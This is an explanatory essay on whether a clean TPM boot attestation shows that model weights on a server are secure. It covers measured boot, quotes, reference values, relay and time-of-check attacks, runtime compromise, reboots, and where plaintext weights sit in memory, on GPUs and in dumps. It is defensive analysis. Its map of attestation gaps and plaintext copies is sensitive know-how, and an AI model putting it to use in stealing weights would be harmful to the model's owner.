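# Does a clean boot attestation show that model weights on a server are secure?

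## What boot attestation proves and what is claimed for it

In boot attestation, a server gives a remote party cryptographic proof of the firmware and operating system it loaded at startup. Network operators use it to check routers and firewalls. A company that runs large AI models can use it to decide which of its servers may hold them. A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers set during training, and a server must have them in memory to run the model.

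It is tempting to read a security conclusion off a successful result: *this node booted known-good software, so the weights on it are safe.* (A node is one server in a cluster, with its processors, memory, GPUs, network cards and management controller.)

A claim that the weights are safe has to cover the whole time that the node holds them, including the months after it starts, because even one stolen copy can't be revoked. Anyone with the file and enough GPUs can run the model indefinitely without having paid to train it, and can train it further to remove its refusals. The original stays where it was, so the owner may not notice the theft.

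In the standards literature, the closest match to this claim is in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2023 as RFC 9334. One of its use cases is protecting a machine learning model. A device proves its state to the manufacturer's service, which then releases either the model or its decryption key. The RFC extends this use case to any confidential data, with the aim to "prevent leaking data via compromised devices". But the part of the device that attests in the example is "some protected environment". In a data centre, that would mean a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware-isolated memory and computation that the host's software cannot read, whereas an ordinary boot attestation describes an ordinary operating system. The use case also sets only a condition for releasing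 the model and guarantees nothing about what happens to it afterwards.

### How a measured boot works

Boot attestation relies on measured boot, in which each stage of the start-up software records a hash of the next stage before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that is always the same for the same file but changes if even one bit of the file changes. The stages send their hashes to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that the operating system can send commands to but cannot rewrite. The TPM stores the hashes in its eight to twenty-four Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), each large enough for one hash.

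When an ordinary Linux server resets, its boot PCRs return to a fixed starting value. The processor then runs a first piece of code, which hashes the main firmware, sends the result to the TPM and starts the firmware. The firmware sets up the hardware and records its own settings, any drivers stored on add-in cards, and the bootloader, the small program that finds and loads the operating system. It then starts the bootloader, which on many Linux machines is GRUB. GRUB records the commands it carries out and every file it reads. These files include the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and lastly the initial file system, a temporary set of files in memory with the programs the kernel needs before it can use the server's real disks.

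Which hash goes into which PCR is a matter of convention. UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists the usual assignments on Linux, of which these matter most:

| What the node loads or reads | What records it | PCR |
|---|---|---|
| Core firmware code | Firmware | 0 |
| Firmware settings and hardware configuration | Firmware | 1 |
| Drivers on add-in cards | Firmware | 2 |
| Bootloader | Firmware | 4 |
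| Partition table | Firmware | 5 |
| Secure Boot state and keys | Firmware | 7 |
| Bootloader commands, kernel command line | GRUB | 8 |
| Kernel and initial file system | GRUB or the kernel | 9 |

The *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standards, sets the rules for the firmware's share of the boot measurements. Use of the PCRs above 7 varies. Some systems pack the boot program, the kernel and the initial file system into a single file, using the format defined in UAPI Group's *UAPI.5 Unified Kernel Images (UKI)*, and record its contents in PCR 11. It is therefore hard to tell what a PCR number refers to without knowing which boot software the node uses.

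A real boot produces many more measurements than the table has rows. The example log in strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events*, from an Ubuntu machine, has 136 entries that went into PCRs.

Nothing measures the first piece of code, which engineers call the root of trust for measurement. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) defines a root of trust as a component that has to behave as expected because "its misbehavior cannot be detected". If that code records a false hash of the firmware, every later entry builds on a false one.

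### The extend rule

With 136 measurements and at most twenty-four registers, the TPM has to combine hashes. It also has to stop later software from erasing earlier records. One rule does both jobs. No command writes a chosen value into a boot PCR. Software can only *extend* the register, and the TPM then computes

new PCR = hash(old PCR followed by the measurement).

For example, suppose a boot has three stages, with measurements m₁ (firmware), m₂ (bootloader) and m₃ (kernel), all recorded in one register that starts at zero. The register's value becomes P₁ = hash(0, m₁), then P₂ = hash(P₁, m₂), then P₃ = hash(P₂, m₃).

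A toy hash makes the arithmetic visible. Let every value have two digits, write the old value and the measurement side by side as a four-digit number, and keep the remainder after division by 97. With measurements 41, 17 and 58:

- 0041 leaves 41
- 4117 leaves 43
- 4358 leaves 90

If an attacker alters the bootloader so that its measurement is 18 instead of 17, the second step becomes 4118, which leaves 44, and the third becomes 4458, which leaves 93. The final value changes from 90 to 93 even though the kernel is the same. The final value also depends on order, so recording the original three measurements as 17, 41, 58 gives 43.

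The altered bootloader cannot erase the 18, because the firmware recorded it before the bootloader ran. It could try to restore the expected result by sending the TPM a false measurement for the kernel. This works against the toy hash, where 4455 leaves 90, so the bootloader can report 55 instead of 58. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a number for SHA-256, the hash that current TPMs use. The older TPM 1.2 uses only SHA-1. Researchers have constructed collisions for SHA-1 (two inputs with the same hash), and Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, advise against relying on it. Their guidance is for routers and switches, but the TPM works the same way in a server.

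### Quotes, logs and who checks them

A TPM lets a remote party verify what its registers (PCRs) contain by signing a report called a *quote*. The remote party first sends a fresh random number, or nonce, and a list of the PCRs it wants. The TPM puts the nonce, the list, a single digest of the listed PCRs, its clock reading and a count of its resets into one structure, which Broken by Design's *TPM2 Quote* describes field by field. The TPM then signs the structure with an attestation key whose private half never leaves the TPM. Malicious software on the node can't edit the quote without invalidating the signature, and a quote saved from before the compromise would contain the wrong nonce.

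The nonce shows only how recent the signature is. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a verifier cannot tell from a nonce how much time passed between the making of a measurement and its collection, and that boot-time values may be old when the TPM signs them. If a node has been running for ninety days, a quote it signed one second ago can contain measurements taken ninety days ago.

A PCR value is also unreadable by itself because it combines dozens of measurements into one number. The node therefore sends its event log too, a list of every measurement with a description of each. The log is unsigned, but the receiver can check it by applying the extend rule to its entries and comparing the result with the signed PCR values. In the toy example, a log of 41, 17, 58 must produce 90. With a proper hash, any other log that an attacker could realistically make up would produce a different value.

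This check covers only the hashes in the log. An engineer who has deployed measured boot more than once warns in *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, an April 2026 blog post on Unmitigated Risk, that event types and descriptions lie outside the hash, so an attacker can change them without changing the PCRs. The TPM also records the measurements it receives without checking whether they are true. According to Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the documentation of a widely used open-source attestation system, anyone who relies on the log also relies on the firmware and bootloader to have written it accurately.

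RFC 9334 supplies the names for the parties. The node is the *attester*. The *verifier* is the service that checks the quote and the log against *reference values*, the hashes it expects to see. The *relying party* is whoever acts on the verdict. For encrypted weights that would typically be the system holding the decryption key. Fedorkow and colleagues list the grounds on which a verifier should refuse to trust a device:

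- the signature is wrong;
- the nonce is not the one the verifier sent;
- the log does not reproduce the signed PCR values;
- entries that matter differ from their known-good values, or the verifier's policy does not accept the log;
- the answer took too long to arrive.

The relying party then applies its own policy to the verifier's result, which may be old. In one arrangement that Birkholz and colleagues describe, the attester keeps the signed result, like a passport, and shows it to several relying parties later.

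### Secure boot is a different thing

Many servers use both secure boot and measured boot. With secure boot, the firmware runs the bootloader only if it was signed with an approved key. Measured boot doesn't block anything, so a node with a malicious bootloader starts normally, and the evidence stays in the TPM until somebody requests it.

Signature checks alone cannot prove to a remote party that a machine enforces them, as the blog post *Roots of Trust are difficult* (mjg59, 2023) explains. A compromised operating system will report that the checks are enforced, and so will compromised firmware. The processor can check the firmware, but processors generally leave the factory with that check switched off, so the remote party would still need to know whether the system maker turned it on. Proof requires the root of trust to record its own policy, including which keys it accepts, before it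 runs any code that an attacker could have changed. In 2023 mjg59 concluded that Intel's Boot Guard did this and found no evidence that AMD's Platform Secure Boot did.

Measurement also catches an attack that secure boot misses. An attacker can install an old bootloader with a known flaw, and the firmware will accept it because the vendor's signature is still valid. Vendors find it hard to revoke such signatures without leaving many machines unable to start. Keylime recommends that the verifier compare the bootloader's hash with a list of current versions, a check the old bootloader fails.

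### How anyone decides what is "known-good"

All of this assumes that the verifier has the right reference values, and in practice this is the weakest part of the procedure. No public database of known-good PCR values exists. The post on Unmitigated Risk gives several reasons, the first being the number of valid combinations. A fleet with three firmware versions, two bootloaders, four kernels and three initial file systems has 72 valid combinations on one hardware model and 360 on five, and any update adds more.

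Small accidents also change the values. ZEDEDA's *Host Platform Configuration PCR 1 Interpretation Guide*, a vendor's help page, names a changed boot order as the most common cause of a new value in PCR 1, often because someone has plugged in or removed a bootable device. Sources disagree somewhat about how far such variation goes. The Unmitigated Risk post describes boot as not fully deterministic, with drivers and devices starting in a different order from one boot to the next. Fedorkow and colleagues expect early start-up, up to and including the kernel, to run in a fixed order and yield one correct value per PCR, and they attribute the unpredictability to what the operating system does later. Their description probably fits a company with thousands of identical servers better than one with a mixed fleet.

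The opacity of the measurements is harder to fix through engineering. Log entries for firmware often give only a memory address and a size. Intel documents some of its measurements only under non-disclosure agreements, and Dell writes data into PCR 6 in a format it has not published. Fedorkow and colleagues require suppliers to provide signed reference values, but their document is informational and not binding, and according to the post most manufacturers provide none. The format meant for publishing such values was still a draft in early 2026, according to IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. One partial exception is the firmware project Dasharo, which documents the measurements its firmware makes.

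Operators instead start a machine that they believe is sound, a "golden image", and record its measurements. The attestation services of Intel, Google and Microsoft use the signed PCR values to confirm that nobody has altered the hashes in the log, and then check the individual entries against a policy, rather than comparing the combined PCR values with an approved list. For the fleet above, this means approving 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 components instead of 72 combinations on one hardware model. Another method is the signed baseline, where the verifier accepts any set of values that the security team has signed. The weakest check covers only the identity of the TPM and ignores the PCRs, so a node can pass attestation without any examination of its software.

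"Known-good" therefore usually means "the same as a machine we approved earlier". If the golden image contained a vulnerable kernel, every node that runs that kernel will match the reference values. If an insider tampered with the build before anyone recorded the hashes, the tampered version becomes the reference. Fedorkow and colleagues call insider attacks on build systems "particularly hard to spot", and they leave it to the device's owner to decide whether the approved software is the right software. The measurements can show that the software is the approved version, but no hash can show whether it has exploitable bugs.

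### What a clean quote establishes

An attestation is clean when all its measurements match the reference values. Strictly speaking, a clean quote shows that a TPM holding a particular private key signed its PCR values after the verifier chose the nonce, and that those values result from recording the attestation's hashes, in the order listed, since the TPM's last reset.

An attestation shows that a node started with particular software only if the signing key belongs to that node and the measurements are complete. The manufacturer's certificate for a TPM does not identify the machine around it, so the operator has to establish that link separately. Otherwise, a compromised node could pass on a quote from a healthy one, or a thief could move a genuine TPM into a counterfeit machine. Practical CoCo's *The Measurement Chain*, a tutorial on attestation, stresses that if one layer fails to measure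 the next, the proof breaks for everything above it. Such gaps occur in practice. The developers of systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux systems, added their own measurements because many firmwares did not record hardware tables that they were supposed to record.

An operator with good hardware and a careful inventory can meet these conditions, and the result is then valuable because it exposes a replaced bootloader or a tampered kernel that would otherwise misreport its own state. But it covers only the software that was measured at boot. Fedorkow and colleagues give the goal of attestation as assurance that a device's software was "authentic and unmodified when the device started", and they explicitly leave out the problem of attesting to memory while a system runs. The weights are normally loaded after the boot measurements are complete, so their safety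 also depends on what has happened on the node since then and who can read its memory.

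## The argument from a clean boot to secure weights, premise by premise

To get from "this node booted approved software" to "the weights on it are safe", an argument needs six premises:

1. The quote is genuine, fresh and from this node.
2. The measurements cover every component that matters, including the firmware of the GPUs, the network cards and the management controller (a small separate computer through which administrators run the server remotely).
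3. The known software is also free of exploitable flaws.
4. Nothing relevant has changed since boot.
5. Unaltered software gives the weights to no one unauthorised.
6. No route to the weights bypasses that software.

If all six premises are true, the weights are secure. Anyone who reads the weights must either use the node's software or bypass it, and premise 6 rules out bypassing it. Premises 1, 2 and 4 establish that the software now running is the approved software. That software denies access to unauthorised readers (premise 5), and nobody can make it do otherwise (premise 3). A clean quote is direct evidence only for parts of premises 1 and 2, so the rest needs other evidence.

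Vendors sometimes state the argument very briefly. In the conclusion to its reference architecture for confidential virtual machines, NVIDIA writes "The model is secure". Its reason is that the model's owner controls the decryption keys, which are released only after successful attestation. That design runs the model inside a TEE, which closes some routes to the weights that stay open on an ordinary server. The same claim about a server with only measured boot would have much weaker support.

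### Where the quote comes from and what it covers

Premise 1 fails if malware on a compromised node forwards the verifier's challenge to a healthy node and passes back the answer. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) describes this as a *cuckoo attack*. Plugging a cable directly into the suspect device does not rule out this attack, because the malware also controls what passes through the device's ports.

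*Proof of Cloud* (2025) treats this kind of relaying as the primary threat to a design that checks a TPM quote against a separate report from a TEE. A crude relay usually fails because the quote and the report don't match. To succeed, the attacker needs a second machine with the right measurements, and a cluster of thousands of identical servers probably has one nearby.

The operator can fix this by keeping an inventory of which TPM key belongs to which machine and having the verifier accept only that key for that machine. Malware on one node cannot make another node's TPM sign with the first node's key. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Keylime does not verify a node's identity by default, but an operator can add the check with a device certificate from the manufacturer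 or a database of keys. An operator who does this and protects the TPMs from theft has good reason to accept premise 1.

Premise 2, about coverage, has become easier to defend because many components can now attest to their own firmware. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how recent network devices report signed measurements through a standard protocol, SPDM. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes a similar process for GPUs, in which the GPU derives its attestation key from a secret fused into the chip and from measurements of its firmware. It then signs a report that a verifier compares with NVIDIA's published reference values.

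But these are separate reports, and a verifier that requests only the TPM quote gets none of them. For example, the switch tray in NVIDIA's GB200 NVL system has its own processor and TPM. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the TPM quote there covers the bootloaders and the firmware settings. Other chips attest to the management controller's image, the processor's firmware, the switch firmware and the configuration of a programmable chip. An earlier version of the documentation limited the TPM part to PCRs 0 and 7, which on the usual assignment leaves out the bootloader and the kernel. The switch tray is not a compute node, but a compute node's GPUs and network cards also have their own attestation.

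There is a larger gap above the firmware. On an ordinary Linux server, the boot measurements end with the kernel and the initial file system. The programs that handle the weights, such as the GPU driver and the inference server (which runs the model and answers requests), usually load later from the main disk. GPU attestation does not fill this gap. According to the answer in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. The person who asked concluded that the host's attestation would have to check it.

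Practical CoCo advises operators to find out whether their operating system measures the application or runs whatever is on the disk. It also reports that Amazon's cloud uses a closed-source tool to modify the operating system of some confidential virtual machines before launch, and that nothing measures the modification. Operators can extend measurement to the application, but with boot attestation alone, premise 2 is false for the software that handles the weights.

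### Known software and running software

The best defence of premise 3 is that a hash identifies a software version exactly. An operator who knows which kernel every node runs can look up the published flaws in it and keep the weights off any node that lacks a patch. This would nearly be enough if unknown flaws were rare and hard to find.

Exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel are at present neither rare nor expensive to find. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that an automated system validated 948 of them in a single run, at a cost of $1.2 million. Each flaw lets someone who can already run programs on a machine gain *root*, or full administrative control. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian news report on the work, puts the cost at $1,279 per exploit (a working attack program),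 compared with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking contests pay for one. The search covered about 7% of the kernel's code. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of catalogued vulnerabilities fixed in each kernel release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000, largely because of AI.

Three facts make the figures less damaging to premise 3 than they look. OpenAI's system also wrote patches, so an operator who installs them quickly has a more secure kernel than before. The exploits need a foothold on the machine, and a node that only serves a model has no ordinary users. The exploits also work less often against a kernel that exposes less of its code. OpenNET reports that 21 of them gained root in the hardened environment that Google uses for its kernel-hacking contest. Still, premise 3 fails if the software has even one exploitable flaw. An operator could more plausibly claim that finding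 and using a flaw that reaches the weights would cost more than the expected attacker can spend.

The support for premise 4, that nothing relevant has changed since boot, depends heavily on when the verifier obtains the quote. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, point out that the boot code in their system takes no outside input, so an attacker cannot feed it crafted data. A quote obtained before the node accepts its first connection is therefore good evidence about the node at that moment, but it becomes weaker evidence once the node starts handling requests. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a node's state can change immediately after it generates its evidence.

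*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) describes the general time-of-check to time-of-use problem, focusing on small embedded devices. An attestation that checks a device's program when the verifier asks gives no information about the program before that check or between checks. The problem is harder for boot attestation, because a new quote does not involve a new check of the software. Thomas and colleagues call mechanisms that record information only at boot "untimely", especially on systems that run for a long time between restarts.

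Suppose nodes A and B have identical hardware, start the same software at 9:00 and load the same weights. At 10:00 an attacker sends B a malformed request that exploits a flaw in its inference server, uses a kernel flaw to gain root, and starts copying the weights out of memory. The attacker does not change the boot files or restart the machine. At 11:00 the verifier sends each node a fresh nonce. The two signatures differ, as they must, but the PCR values are the same, each node's log reproduces those values, and both attestations are clean.

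The verifier has the same boot measurements from both nodes, so no rule for judging those measurements, however strict, can accept A and reject B. The TPM worked correctly, because B did start with the approved software.

An attacker on B would often leave traces that some other check could find. Thomas and colleagues loaded a ready-made malicious module into a running Linux kernel, and a tool that re-examines the kernel's code and data in memory detected it at the next check. But suppose the attacker on B finishes copying at 10:30, removes the malware and repairs the kernel. At 11:00, B's software is in the same state as A's, and even a perfect inspection would find nothing wrong. Thomas and colleagues assume an adversary who can do this, and they write, "Disclosing a secret is a persistent result even if the cause is transitory." Premise 4 therefore has to cover every moment between boot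 and the present, because the weights could have been copied in that time even if the node's present state matches its state at boot.

### Intact software can still leak

Boot attestation tests integrity, or whether the code is unchanged, at start-up. The claim that the weights are safe is mainly about a different property, confidentiality, which concerns who can read the data.

A node can have integrity without confidentiality, or the reverse. If an administrator logs in with a valid password and copies the weights to a portable drive, every program has worked as its developers intended. The node's integrity is intact, but the weights are no longer confidential. If an engineer installs a kernel patch that the security team has not approved yet, the node will fail its next boot attestation even though nobody has read the weights.

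An attacker with a suitable information leak can also read secrets from the kernel without changing any code. OpenNET counts 291 exploits in OpenAI's results that leak information, besides those that gain root.

Keylime's threat model assumes an attacker who fully controls the node's file system and memory, except for the components that produce the attestation. An attack succeeds under this model if the verifier reports the wrong outcome for the node, so an attacker who reads all the weights from memory but leaves the attestation result correct has not defeated Keylime. This is a sensible definition of success for an attestation system, but a claim that the weights are secure needs a different one.

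Premise 5 is that unaltered software keeps unauthorised people out, which connects integrity to confidentiality. It is most plausible for a system that measures its access rules along with its code. Thomas and colleagues do this on Linux. Their start-up script records a hash of the policy for SELinux, a kernel feature that controls which programs may open which files and can restrict even root. The system then locks the policy until the next boot. A clean quote from such a machine shows that it started with particular restrictions in force, which a reviewer can read to judge whether they protect the weights.

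Most servers have no policy that strict. By default, root on an ordinary Linux machine can read any file and the memory of most programs, so anyone with root can read the weights even if the software is unaltered. Even with a strict policy, the node needs a source for who is authorised. Companies commonly keep their lists of users and groups in a separate identity system, which changes whenever someone joins or leaves, and no PCR contains it. If an attacker logs in with an administrator's stolen password, the node treats the attacker's requests as authorised and carries them out.

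People can also disagree about who counts as authorised. A company that rents servers to run its model may not want the cloud provider's staff to see the weights, while the provider's software treats some of those staff as legitimate administrators. A boot attestation can therefore be clean by the provider's standards without satisfying the model's owner.

The objection to premise 6 is that devices inside a server can read some of its memory without going through the software on the main processor, and so can a person with the right equipment and physical access. The premise has a reasonable defence, since servers have hardware that can confine each device to its own part of memory, and a guarded building keeps most people away from the machines. But that hardware has to be switched on and set up correctly, and no quote contains evidence about the guards.

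Attestation designs tend to assume premise 6 or something close to it. Keylime excludes attacks that modify the TPM or the management controller. Thomas and colleagues assume that nobody can alter the hardware or the start-up firmware, either in the supply chain or after installation. These assumptions are fair for testing one mechanism at a time, but they are harder to accept in a claim that the weights are safe from a national intelligence agency, which may realistically be able to tamper with hardware.

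### How strong a clean quote is as evidence

A clean quote can fail to prove that a node is secure and still be good evidence. Bayes' rule shows how much it should change an estimate of the risk:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(clean quote if compromised) / P(clean quote if not compromised)

The odds of an event are the probability that it happened divided by the probability that it did not, so a 1% probability means odds of 1 to 99. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If a compromised node is much less likely than a sound one to give a clean quote, the ratio is small and a clean quote greatly lowers the risk. If the ratio is 1, a clean quote does not change the risk.

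The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that 1% of nodes have had their boot software tampered with. A tampered node gives a clean quote with probability 0.05, perhaps because the attacker relays a quote from a healthy machine. An untampered node does so with probability 0.99, since harmless changes such as a new boot order sometimes spoil the result. Then

posterior odds = (0.01 / 0.99) × (0.05 / 0.99) ≈ 0.00051,

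or a probability of about 0.05%. In a fleet of 100,000 nodes, 1,000 would be tampered with and 50 of those would pass. Of the 99,000 sound nodes, 98,010 would pass. A node with a clean quote therefore has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of boot tampering, down from 1 in 100.

A failed attestation is even more informative. In the same fleet, 950 tampered nodes and 990 sound ones would fail, so a failure raises the probability of tampering from 1% to about 49%. Thomas and colleagues similarly describe attestation as a way to inform the people who need to know about a problem, rather than a way to prevent it.

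By contrast, a clean quote is not evidence against a runtime compromise like the one on node B, in which an attacker takes control of software after the node has started and leaves the boot measurements unchanged. Suppose again that 1% of nodes are affected. An affected node gives a clean quote with probability 0.99, the same as an unaffected one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of compromise stays at 1%.

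If the two kinds of compromise are independent, the total risk before the quote is about 2%, and a clean quote reduces it to about 1.05%. Even boot attestation that caught every case of boot tampering would remove only another 0.05 percentage points, leaving the 1% risk from runtime compromise.

Asking for more quotes from the same boot adds almost nothing, because they are not independent pieces of evidence.

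The likelihood of 0.05 is also an average over very different attacks. For an altered bootloader it may be far too high, since the bootloader's hash goes into a PCR before the bootloader runs. For malicious network card firmware that the host never measures, the right figure would be close to 0.99, and a clean quote would be little or no evidence against the attack. The formula should therefore use a separate likelihood for each attack instead of one for compromise in general.

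### What reboots change

Restarting a node more often seems like an easy way to make premise 4 hold. A reboot clears malware that exists only in memory and produces new measurements, so frequent reboots leave less time for anything to change after each boot.

Suppose a node has a 0.001 chance of runtime compromise each day (again an invented figure). The chance of at least one compromise in *n* days is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Suppose also that the attacker keeps control until the next reboot, which always removes the malware.

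| Reboot interval | Chance of a compromise since the last boot, just before the next one | Average time under an attacker's control per year | Chance of at least one compromise in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1% | about 4 hours | 31% |
| 7 days | 0.7% | about 31 hours | 31% |
| 30 days | 3% | about 5 days | 31% |
| No reboot during the year | 31% | about 59 days | 31% |

Under these assumptions, frequent reboots greatly shorten an attacker's stay but don't change the chance that one gets in during the year, because the risk of a break-in is the same every day, whether or not the node has just restarted.

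Shortening an attacker's access helps against many kinds of attack. Someone who wants to read users' conversations for months, or to use the GPUs, loses access at each reboot. But an attacker may need only one visit to steal weights. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, so most intruders would have time to finish even with daily reboots. Rebooting can't undo the theft, even if it restores the node's integrity. Reboots would reliably interrupt the copying only if something slowed it enough to take longer than the interval between them.

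The numbers are also for a single node, and a company may run the same model on many. If 1,000 nodes each had an independent 0.001 chance of being compromised per day, the chance that at least one was compromised on a given day would be about 63%. The true figure could be quite different, because identical nodes have identical flaws and so their compromises are unlikely to be independent. But a thief needs only one copy of the weights, so the owner has to worry about every node.

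The assumption of constant risk also matters. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) finds that periodic restarts of computers that control physical equipment work best when an attack is unlikely to succeed soon after a restart. Daily reboots would prevent the theft, and sharply reduce the yearly risk, if an intruder needed three days of uninterrupted work on a node to reach the weights. They help much less if the intruder can succeed in the first hour. An attacker with a ready-made exploit probably needs closer to an hour than three days.

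*M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, gives a global median dwell time (the period between a break-in and its discovery) of 14 days for 2025, up from 11. Daily or weekly reboots would cut many of these intrusions short if the intruder's code was only in memory. Mandiant also reports that sophisticated espionage groups, the most likely thieves of model weights, aim for extreme persistence.

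That makes the remaining assumption, that malware does not survive the reboot, the most doubtful. *n-m-Variant Systems* (2019), which proposes a way to refresh cloud web servers regularly, warns that a compromised server may alter its permanent storage and be compromised again when it reads that storage after the refresh. If the attacker has altered a file that the boot process measures, the next attestation will fail. But the boot process usually doesn't measure start-up scripts on the main disk, so a node with malware in one of them will give a clean quote after every reboot and run the malware again a few minutes later. The attacker may not need to leave anything behind, because a stolen password or an unpatched flaw works just as well after a reboot.

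## Where readable weights lie on a running node and who can reach them

An intruder who gets into a running node, with a stolen password or through an unpatched flaw, usually finds the weights already decrypted, often in more than one place. For example, an ordinary Linux node without confidential computing might keep the model file on an encrypted local disk. When the inference server starts, it loads the weights from the disk through main memory to the GPUs, leaving some copies along the way.

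| Where the weights are | Form | How long they stay | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted disk | Ciphertext | Until someone deletes the file | Anyone who also has the key |
| Page cache | Plaintext | Until the kernel reuses the memory or the node restarts | Programs with permission to open the file, root, the kernel |
| Inference server's own memory | Plaintext | Until the server frees it | The server, root, the kernel |
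| Transfer buffers | Plaintext | Usually under a second for each piece | The server, root, the kernel, the GPU |
| GPU memory | Plaintext | As long as the node serves the model | The server, the GPU driver, root through either of them |
| Swap, crash dumps, checkpoints | Plaintext unless encrypted separately | Until something overwrites or deletes them | Root, and anyone who gets hold of an unencrypted file or disk |

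### Why disk encryption leaves plaintext in memory

The usual disk encryption on Linux, LUKS, works below the file system. A read from the model file goes as follows:

1. The inference server asks the file system for part of the file.
2. The file system works out which disk blocks contain that part and requests them.
3. The encryption layer fetches the blocks and decrypts them with a key that it keeps in kernel memory.
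4. The kernel puts the plaintext in the page cache, the main memory in which it keeps the contents of recently used files, and passes it to the server.

The page cache sits above the encryption layer, so everything in it is plaintext. The next read of the same part of the file comes from memory, with no decryption. Disk encryption protects the weights if someone steals the disk or the server is switched off, but while the disk is unlocked, any program with permission to open the file gets the plaintext.

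The kernel ties cached data to the file, not to the program that read it, so it keeps the data after the inference server exits in case another program reads the same file. It drops the data when it needs the memory for something else, when someone deletes the file, or when an administrator clears the cache. On a node with plenty of spare memory, that could be weeks later. A company that stops serving a model on a node and gives the node other work therefore can't assume the weights are gone from memory.

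A program's private memory is a little safer. Linux reclaims it when the program exits and clears it before another program can use it. With the usual settings, though, Linux clears the memory only when it is about to be reused, so plaintext can remain in freed memory for a while. The kernel can read that plaintext, but other programs can't.

An operator can keep plaintext weights out of the page cache by encrypting the model file and having the inference server decrypt it. The cache then contains only ciphertext, and the first plaintext copy is in the server process's memory. Reading the file with direct I/O, which bypasses the cache, has a similar effect. Both methods remove the plaintext copy that can remain after the server process exits, but root can still read the process's memory while it runs.

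### From main memory to the GPUs

Some inference servers map the model file into their memory and use the page cache directly, without making a second copy. Others read the file into private memory, so main memory may contain the weights twice. The weights can also stay in main memory for some time before the server moves them to the GPU, for example while it checks their hash. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that checking the hash of a 100 GB model on the main processor can take several minutes. At the same speed, a 1 TB model would take half an hour or more.

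The server then copies the weights, piece by piece, into transfer buffers, which are areas of main memory that the kernel has fixed in place so that a device can use them. The GPU fetches each piece over PCIe, the connection between the processor and the devices. It does this by *direct memory access* (DMA), in which a device reads or writes main memory by itself. Each piece normally overwrites the one before it, but the final piece can stay until the server frees the buffer.

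On an ordinary node, PCIe traffic is unencrypted. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* cites earlier work that reconstructed deep learning models by intercepting traffic on the memory and PCIe connections. This route is less likely than a login with administrator rights, because an attacker would need equipment on the connection or control of a device attached to it.

The weights "must ultimately be in plaintext within the GPU's device memory at runtime" for the GPU to compute with them, according to the same paper. The GPU uses them for every request, so they stay there for weeks or months. An operator can avoid the page cache and clean up the buffers, but no loading method removes this copy, and confidential computing can only restrict who reaches it.

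If a model is too large for one GPU, the server splits it across several GPUs, and a full copy exists only across the whole set. Spoczynski and Melara point out that transfers between GPUs increasingly bypass the main processor to save time. A network card can write to GPU memory in the same way. Security software running on the main processor can monitor the commands that set up these transfers, but the data never passes through that processor.

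### Swap, crash dumps and checkpoints

When main memory runs short, Linux can move parts of a program's private memory to an area on disk called swap. If the weights are in private memory and swap is not encrypted, this can leave plaintext weights on the disk, even after a restart. Cached files don't normally go to swap, because the kernel can drop them and read them again.

If the inference server crashes, Linux may save its memory to a file for debugging. By default this dump leaves out mapped files and GPU memory, but an engineer can also turn on a GPU dump. A kernel crash can produce a much larger dump, up to all of main memory, though administrators often configure it to skip cached files and programs' memory. One risk is that engineers pass dumps to colleagues or a vendor's support staff, who may not have permission to read the weights.

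Checkpoints are deliberate copies. A training job saves the weights at intervals so that a failure doesn't destroy days of work. A serving node may save a converted version of the model, or a snapshot of the running server so that it can restart faster. Each new file has its own permissions and may be on a disk with different encryption or none. Reading the file back also fills the page cache again.

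An operator can turn off swap and dumps and send checkpoints to an encrypted store. But these settings are mostly in files on the main disk, which boot measurements don't usually cover. Kernel crash dumps are a partial exception, because the setting that reserves memory for them is normally on the kernel command line. GRUB records that command line in PCR 8, so a verifier can tell whether the node reserved any memory for dumps.

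### How many full copies a node holds

A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1 TB. Spoczynski and Melara put the largest foundation models at that size or larger.

The test server in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* has eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in total, so it can't hold this model in GPU memory. The owner could split the model across two such servers, with 500 GB on each, leaving 17.5 GB per GPU for the working data of users' requests. Reducing the weights to 4 bits per parameter would halve the model to 500 GB, so one server could hold a full copy.

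Newer servers have much more memory. NVIDIA's DGX B200, also with eight GPUs, has 1,440 GB of GPU memory and 2 TB of main memory, expandable to 4 TB. The 8-bit model fits in GPU memory with 440 GB left over, and main memory can hold a second full copy in the page cache. If the inference server also reads the file into private memory before sending it to the GPUs, a node with 4 TB could briefly hold three copies. Two copies of a 4-bit version would fit in GPU memory alone.

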